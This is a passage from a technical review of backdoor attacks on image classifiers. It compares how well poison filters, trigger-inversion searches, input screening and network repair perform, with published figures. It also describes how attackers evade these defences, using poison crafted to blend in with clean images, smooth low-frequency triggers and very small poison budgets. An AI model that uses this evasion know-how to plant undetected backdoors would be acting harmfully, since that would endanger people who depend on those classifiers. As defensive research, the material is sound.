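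Datasets with more classes usually have fewer images in each class. A covariance matrix in 55 dimensions has 1,540 distinct entries, which is more than the number of images per class in CIFAR-100 (500) or ImageNet (about 1,300). Hayase and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10. There is direct evidence that spectral signatures detect poison less well on datasets with more classes. *PiDAn* (2022) reports that the filter caught less than half of the poison images on ImageNet and less than 30% on German traffic signs, even though it deleted 15% of the samples.

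The most extreme case is dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, planted a backdoor during the compression, then ran SPECTRE on equal numbers of clean and poison images from the target class. SPECTRE classified 40% to 80% of the images correctly on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 50%, and 50% to 100% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. This is a harsh test, because SPECTRE relies on poison being a small minority and on each class having enough images to estimate a covariance. The results show that the filter doesn't work on tiny datasets, but they are weak evidence of how it performs on ordinary ones.

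### Separable representations

All three filters rely on a difference between the representations of clean and poison images. The 2021 survey of attacks and defences notes that this difference is small for the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE's results on that trigger suggest that the difference often exists but lies in a direction that ordinary clustering misses.

Qi and Xie's team tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20 and 150 poison images. They included a fourth filter, SCAn, which tests whether a class's representations fit one group or a mixture of two. The table gives the share of poison images each filter removed, averaged over three runs.

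| Filter | Patch | Blended image | Input-aware | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 87.8% | 94.4% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 30.6% | 33.3% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

All four filters caught the patch, but two completely missed the blended trigger, which covers the whole picture as stripes do. Spectral signatures removed just over half of the images poisoned with the blended trigger, and the attack succeeded 58.6% of the time after retraining, compared with 89.0% without a filter. After filtering with SPECTRE, it succeeded 5.7% of the time.

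Spectral signatures did much better here than in the 2021 comparison, where they detected none of 125 single-pixel or striped images. The two studies don't conflict, because a patch is a stronger trigger than one pixel and the networks also differed.

The assumption that poison images can be separated from clean ones can fail when an attacker works against it. Qi and colleagues designed poison images to blend in with clean ones, and SPECTRE removed less than 7% of them, leaving attack success rates of 69% and 95%. This agrees with the low silhouette scores that Tajalli and colleagues measured for some attacks in 2026. A detection is good evidence of poison, but a clean result doesn't rule out an attacker who planned for the filter.

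Another approach is to use the representations of a network that hasn't learned the backdoor. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses the pretrained model CLIP to help separate clean images from poison ones. CLIP wasn't trained on the poison images, so they can't shape its representations.

### Budgets of 10 to 30 images

Hayase and colleagues also ran their filter on attacks with 31 and 15 poison images.

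| Trigger | 31 images: success without a filter | 31 images: removed by SPECTRE | 15 images: success without a filter | 15 images: removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 7.5% | 30 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Stripes | 31.8% | 28 | 0.3% | 0 |
| Two sets of stripes | 5.7% | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Correct labels, perturbation | 5.1% | 31 | 1.8% | 0 |
| Correct labels, blending | 2.2% | 0 | 1.0% | 0 |

Spectral signatures removed none of these images, and activation clustering removed at most one in any test. SPECTRE can find about 30 ordinary poison images among 5,000 clean ones, though not for every trigger. However, all the attacks with 31 images had success rates below 33%, which is outside the range in which Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE guessed the target class correctly.

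SPECTRE found none of the 15-image attacks, but those attacks did no harm. The two-coordinate example helps to explain why it missed them. With ten poison images instead of 250, the variance in the second coordinate would rise from 1 to only 1.07, so a small error in the covariance estimate could hide them. Total distance from the centre doesn't help much when there are many dimensions. If the representations had 85 normally distributed coordinates, about 30 of the 5,000 clean deer would lie further out than a typical poison image, so the filter would miss it because it would delete only 15 images.

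Missing a few poison images matters more now that ten optimised images or 20 checkerboard images can plant a working backdoor. Hayase and Oh cite both spectral signatures and SPECTRE in their October 2022 paper but do not test either filter on their optimised images. Those images might be easier to find than ordinary poison images, because a stronger backdoor may leave a stronger signature, or harder to find, because the optimiser makes them resemble clean trucks more closely. Running SPECTRE on a network trained with ten of them would test this directly.

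## Detecting a backdoor in a finished model or an incoming image

A developer who downloads a trained network rarely receives its training set, so they usually can't filter out the poison images. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who wants to use a third party's classifier in a safety-critical system and has only the network and a few clean images. The developer can search the network for a trigger, screen incoming images, or alter the network to try to remove any backdoor.

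### Trigger inversion and Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion is a search for the smallest pattern that sends all images to one class. Most inversion methods build on Neural Cleanse, from 2019, which looks for the two parts of a patch trigger, the mask *M* and the pattern *P*. For a suspected target class *t* and *n* clean images, it minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-M)\odot x_i+M\odot P),\,t\big)+\lambda\sum_{p}|M_p|$$

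The loss 𝓛 is low when the network gives the label *t* to images that carry the pattern. The sum over pixels *p* is the size penalty, to which each covered pixel adds in proportion to its opacity. Without the penalty, the search could cover every image with a photograph of a deer, and even a clean network would label them all "deer".

The developer runs the search once for every class. A planted trigger is a shortcut into the target class, so that class should need a much smaller mask than the others. Neural Cleanse treats the network as backdoored if one mask is unusually small.

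This suits a patch, because an opaque 3 × 3 patch has a total mask value of only 9, out of a possible 1,024 on a CIFAR image. Stripes need a larger total because they cover the whole image. To imitate a sine wave with Δ = 20 and *f* = 6 on a mid-grey image, the search needs a mask value of about 0.16 at the peaks and 0.1 on average, which adds up to about 100. That may not be unusually small compared with the masks for the clean classes. A very faint wave needs a smaller total, about 24 for Δ = 6 and *f* = 8.

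A mask and a pattern also can't reproduce stripes exactly. The sine wave adds the same amount to every image, but the mask pulls each pixel towards a fixed colour. On a dark pixel with a value of 30, a mask value of 0.16 raises a bright stripe by about 35 steps and lowers a dark stripe by about 5, instead of changing each by 20. A penalty on the sum of the mask values also tends to push many of them to exactly zero, so the search tends to find a compact pattern even when the real trigger is spread out.

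### Widening the search with UNICORN

In *UNICORN*, Wang and Mei's team let the search also choose φ, which in their general trigger formula converts the image into another form before the mask acts. One neural network learns the conversion and a second learns to reverse it. The search looks for a trigger that produces the target label under four limits:

1. Converting a clean image and converting it back must return nearly the same image.
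2. The mask may cover at most 10% of the converted image.
3. The structural similarity between the original and triggered images must exceed 0.85.
4. The trigger must act through a small group of activations. The search takes about a tenth of the last convolutional layer's activations from a triggered image and the rest from an unrelated clean one, and the network must still output the target class.

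The last limit keeps the search from returning an arbitrary distortion that fools the network. On an EfficientNet-B0, removing this limit cut the success rate of the recovered trigger from 98.95% to 68.08% for a patch and from 95.99% to 68.78% for a sine wave.

Wang and Mei's team compared UNICORN with Neural Cleanse on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using ten clean images per class. The table gives the share of test images that the recovered trigger sent to the target class. For three of the triggers, the team also counted how many of 20 backdoored networks each method identified.

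| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse: success of recovered trigger | UNICORN: success of recovered trigger | Neural Cleanse: networks identified | UNICORN: networks identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Blended image | 90.75% | 99.74% | – | – |
| Sine wave | 89.69% | 99.17% | – | – |
| Colour filter (1977) | 63.63% | 96.54% | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Warping | 61.90% | 99.95% | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
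| Rounding | 55.83% | 99.33% | – | – |

Each method also wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks.

Neural Cleanse did almost as well on the sine wave as on the patch, better than the mask penalty would suggest. But a recovered pattern can work without resembling the stripes, and its mask can still be too large for Neural Cleanse to flag the network. The experiment didn't measure how often either method identifies a network with a sine-wave backdoor, so the 89.69% is not a detection rate. Neural Cleanse clearly fails on filters and warping, because no fixed set of pixels can imitate them.

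UNICORN's advantage on the colour filter comes mostly from its wider search. Adding the limit on activations to Neural Cleanse raised its detection accuracy only from 52.5% to 55.0%, where guessing gives 50%. UNICORN reached 97.5%, but it takes 2.7 times as long to run.

UNICORN's results vary with the network and dataset. On a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, its recovered triggers succeeded 98.51% of the time for the patch and 94.14% for the sine wave. On a DenseNet-169 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, they succeeded 92.45% and 85.50% of the time. UNICORN flags a network when a recovered trigger succeeds more than 90% of the time, so it would have detected the patch backdoor in the DenseNet-169 but not the sine-wave one.

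### Searching without seeing inside the network

Neural Cleanse and UNICORN use gradients, so they need access to the network's weights. DeBackdoor needs only the class probabilities the network outputs for input images, so a developer can use it even when the supplier provides the network as a program that hides its weights.

Without gradients, the search has to try triggers and compare their success rates, but a small improvement in a trigger usually changes no labels at all. Popovic and colleagues therefore replace the attack success rate with a smooth version:

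$$\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{1}{1+e^{-k\delta_i}}$$

Here *b* is the number of clean images, δᵢ is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, and *k* is a constant. Suppose *k* is 10 and a change to the trigger raises δ from −0.3 to −0.2 for one image. The network still gives the same label, but that image's contribution rises from 0.05 to 0.12, so the search can detect the improvement.

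The search uses simulated annealing:

1. Start with a random trigger of a given type, such as a patch.
2. Make a small random change. For a patch, this means altering a pixel, moving the patch or changing its shape.
3. Keep the change if the score improves. If the score gets worse, keep it anyway with a probability that falls towards zero as the search goes on.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, and run the whole search for every target class.

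Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search move on from a mediocre trigger. Two earlier methods for black-box networks, AEVA and B3D, accept only improvements and did worse.

Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, using patch and blended-pattern triggers. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network receives a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. This probability was 1 for both triggers on wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on vision transformers trained on traffic signs. It was 0.9 for patches on small networks trained on MNIST. Some of those patches were 10 × 10 pixels on a 28 × 28 image, large enough to draw over the digit, so DeBackdoor's search could find patches that fooled clean networks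 too.

A score that perfectly separates backdoored networks from clean ones can still lead to the wrong verdict on a single network, because the developer has to pick a threshold. Popovic and colleagues use 95%, and networks with warping backdoors averaged above that. But networks with LIRA, an attack that generates faint noise for each image, averaged 75.0% on CIFAR-10 when one class was the target, while clean networks averaged 15.8%. The 95% threshold would miss a typical LIRA network in this setting, and a developer with only one network has no others to calibrate a lower threshold on.

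The developer must also guess the type of trigger. Stripes would probably be easy to add, because they need only an amplitude, frequency, direction and phase, whereas a patch needs a value for every pixel. The experiments did not include a sine wave, and the closest test used blended patterns.

### Blending incoming images

STRIP, from 2019, inspects images after the classifier has gone into use. It exploits the fact that a trigger often keeps working when the rest of the picture changes, as Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, explain. STRIP blends the incoming image with a series of clean ones, runs each blend through the network and measures the entropy of the prediction:

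$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\log_2 p_c$$

where *p*ᶜ is the probability of class *c*. A clean truck blended with a frog, a ship and a horse should give uncertain and varying predictions. If the network spreads its prediction evenly over four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. If the truck carries a trigger that survives the blending, the network might answer "deer" with 99% confidence each time, for an entropy of about 0.1 bits. STRIP flags images whose average entropy is unusually low.

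STRIP should work better when more of the trigger survives blending. Mixing two images equally leaves a difference of about 127 intensity levels between a patch's black and white pixels, but it reduces the amplitude of stripes from 20 to 10 and overlays them with the other photograph's texture. Stripes should therefore be harder for STRIP to detect than an opaque patch. A backdoor that responds only to trucks could also escape detection, because blending may hide the truck.

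A related method, SCALE-UP, multiplies the pixel values instead of blending images, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In CIFAR-100 tests by Abad and Krček's team, attacks still succeeded against SCALE-UP 48.6% of the time when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, and 84.3% of the time when 20% was, averaged over several triggers and networks.

### Traces in the high frequencies

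A screening method can also work without the network by checking the image for high frequencies, which are weak in photographs. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, applied the cosine transform to images with eight kinds of trigger and found unusually strong high frequencies in all of them. A patch adds high frequencies through its sharp edges. A blended picture adds them because it is unrelated to the image beneath it, so neighbouring pixels differ more than in either picture alone.

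The team trained a small network to separate the transforms of clean images from those of altered ones. They altered the training images with random white or coloured rectangles, noise, shadows and faint copies of other photographs, but used none of the triggers in the test. The table gives the share of triggered images caught by this detector and by one trained on ordinary pixels.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, frequencies | Traffic signs, frequencies | CIFAR-10, pixels |
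|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 90.50% | 92.55% | 1.38% |
| Trojan square (computed from a network) | 99.82% | 99.94% | 12.59% |
| Small picture of an object | 99.61% | 95.00% | 10.24% |
| Watermark | 99.99% | 100% | 72.19% |
| Blended cartoon | 96.30% | 99.43% | 30.90% |
| Faint change to the whole image | 99.99% | 100% | 56.46% |
| Change limited to a few pixels | 100% | 99.94% | 0% |

The plain white square was the hardest trigger to detect on both datasets. This is consistent with the fact that a uniform patch has more of its energy in low frequencies than a checkered one.

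False alarms are a bigger problem than the detection rates suggest. Half the test images were clean, so the reported accuracies imply that the detector flagged about 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 12% of clean traffic signs. If one CIFAR-10 image in 1,000 carried a trigger, the detector would raise more than 20 false alarms for each trigger it caught. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 and applied to traffic signs caught 99.61% of the white squares but flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered ones reduced the false alarm rate to about 17%.

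Zeng and Park's team did not test a sine-wave trigger. Its vertical stripes add nothing to the corner of the transform where both frequencies are high. The detector's training images contained no stripes, so it may not have learned to detect the few large coefficients that stripes produce. The one-pixel checkerboard falls in that corner and should be much easier to detect.

The same team built a smooth trigger to show how an attacker could avoid the high frequencies. Starting from a blank pattern, they repeatedly computed the change that would push a trained network towards classifying images as a target class, blurred that change with a low-pass filter and added it to the pattern. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the smooth trigger succeeded on 97.25% of images, and clean accuracy fell from 85.50% to 84.54%. Blurring existing patches and photographs instead gave an average success rate of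 75.54%.

The search for the smooth pattern continues until the pattern causes a chosen error rate on a network without a backdoor. Some of the 97.25% may therefore be an adversarial effect that needed no poisoning. This may also be why the smooth trigger worked so well even though evidence from other experiments favours high frequencies.

On traffic signs, the original detector caught 55.31% of images with a smooth trigger. Adding smooth triggers to its training data raised this to 85.53%. On CIFAR-10, a similarly retrained detector reduced the attack's success rate from 97.25% to 19.72% and caught 89.37% of images with blurred triggers that were not in its training data. Many triggers leave high-frequency traces, but not all do, so a detector also needs to be trained on smooth ones.

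### Repairing the network

A developer can try to remove a backdoor without first finding the trigger. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of clean images.

Fine-pruning (2018) assumes that the neurons used by the backdoor have low activations on clean images. It removes the least active neurons in the last convolutional layer until clean accuracy starts to drop, then fine-tunes the remaining network.

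Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, use two copies of the backdoored network. They fine-tune one copy on clean images and call it the teacher. The other copy, the student, then trains on the same images and is penalised for differing from the teacher in where its activations are strong. At each position in the image, the method squares the activation *F* of every channel *c* and adds up the results:

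$$A=\sum_{c}|F_c|^2$$

The result is an attention map. The penalty is the distance between the two networks' maps after scaling each to length 1. Fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger, so matching the maps weakens the student's response too. Because each map combines all the channels, the penalty also affects neurons that clean images don't activate.

In adversarial neuron pruning, Wu and Wang find the sensitive neurons by giving each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1. They adjust these values so that the network stays accurate both normally and under the small rescaling of its weights that harms accuracy most. They then remove every neuron whose value is below 0.2. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but about 11 million weights, so a few hundred clean images are enough to set the masks.

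The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 before and after repair. Li and Lyu's team used WRN-16-1, a 16-layer wide residual network, and 5% of the clean training data. That network had learned all six triggers in their study, with success rates from 95.16% to 100%. Wu and Wang used a ResNet-18 and 1% of the data.

| Network | Method | Patch: before | Patch: after | Sine wave: before | Sine wave: after |
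|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-16-1 | Fine-tuning | 100% | 17.18% | 99.91% | 9.18% |
| WRN-16-1 | Fine-pruning | 100% | 99.73% | 99.91% | 74.26% |
| WRN-16-1 | Attention distillation | 100% | 4.77% | 99.91% | 2.52% |
| ResNet-18 | Fine-tuning | 99.97% | 11.70% | 94.26% | 0.40% |
| ResNet-18 | Fine-pruning | 99.97% | 5.34% | 94.26% | 0.32% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial neuron pruning | 99.97% | 0.45% | 94.26% | 0.28% |

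Fine-pruning hardly affected the patch backdoor on WRN-16-1 but nearly eliminated it on the other network. Li and Lyu's team suspect that WRN-16-1 has too few neurons in its last convolutional layer, so the same neurons serve both the backdoor and the ordinary classes. Although WRN stands for "wide residual network", this one is no wider than the basic design, and its last convolutional layer has 64 channels, compared with 512 in a ResNet-18. More clean data didn't help fine-pruning on WRN-16-1, which supports their explanation.

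Every method left the sine-wave attack with a lower success rate than the patch attack. Labelling may contribute to this difference, since the original sine-wave attack keeps labels correct and the patch attack changes them. But correct labels alone don't make a backdoor easy to remove. Fine-tuning WRN-16-1 still left the correctly labelled patch attack of Turner and colleagues with a 75.08% success rate.

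The repairs also reduced clean accuracy. Attention distillation lowered it from 85.65% to 81.17% on the network with the patch backdoor and from 84.36% to 81.95% on the one with the sine wave. A clean network with 82% accuracy would misclassify about 2% of images as the target class, so the 2.52% for the sine wave is close to the rate expected without a backdoor. Adversarial neuron pruning lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points with the patch and 0.2 points with the sine wave.

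Attention distillation depends heavily on the amount of clean data. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set instead of 5%, it only reduced the six attacks' average success rate from 99.04% to 35.93%.

### The 2025 review of defences

Abad and Krček's team tested whether published defences work outside the conditions their inventors chose. They ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences, five attacks and four architectures, using each defence's default settings. The attacks included a patch, a blended image, warping and the clean-label attack Narcissus, but none used a sine-wave trigger.

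Attention distillation was among the best defences on CIFAR-100. It reduced the success rate of simple triggers to 1% or less, but the average success rate over all the attacks was between 20.5% and 33.2%, depending on the poisoning rate. On full ImageNet, it severely reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

Only Meta-Sift worked there, with an attack success rate of at most 0.7% and a clean accuracy of about 71%. It works on the dataset before training, so a developer who has only the finished network cannot use it. Nearly 60% of the 183 defences in the review are meant for such developers.

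The team also tested three detectors, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, on ten poisoned models in each setting. The detectors generally found successful patch attacks on several architectures but missed successful Narcissus attacks. On average, they did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks.

Default settings probably made some defences look worse than they would after tuning, as the team acknowledges, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious way to tune them. Results can also vary by chance. In ten runs with a patch on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half the defences. Only about 58% of the papers tested an attacker who knows about the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

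### A detector tested on three architectures

Berta and colleagues tested a detector for semantic backdoors, which have no patch or stripes, on WideResNet-28-10, ConvNeXt V2 and a vision transformer. To plant a semantic backdoor, the attacker adds ordinary photographs of something outside the classifier's task to the training images for one of its classes. Any photograph of that kind then activates the backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the added photographs were all the images from one of the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100.

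The detector is for an inspector who orders a network from a supplier and knows the clean training set and the training procedure. The inspector trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored reference networks. To measure the distance between two networks, the inspector gives both the same test images, measures how much their raw class scores differ on each image, and takes the standard deviation of those differences. The inspector classifies a suspect network as backdoored if its median distance from the clean networks exceeds a threshold derived from the reference networks.

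Berta and colleagues measure detection by adding the share of backdoored networks identified to the share of clean networks cleared, then subtracting 1. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.

| Network | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96% | 92% | 1.00 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 90% | 84% | 0.86 |
| Vision transformer | 82% | 78% | 1.00 |

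The table is weak evidence that ConvNeXt is harder to inspect, because with 28 networks per architecture, its score of 0.86 means two mistakes, and a ResNet-18 scored the same.

Trigger inversion did much worse on semantic backdoors. K-Arm, which found all 20 patch-backdoored networks in the UNICORN experiments, scored 0.36 on ordinary ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 0 on Imagenette. It looks for a small pattern, which a semantic backdoor doesn't have. Berta and colleagues did not test their detector on patches or stripes, and they recommend using existing pattern detectors alongside it.
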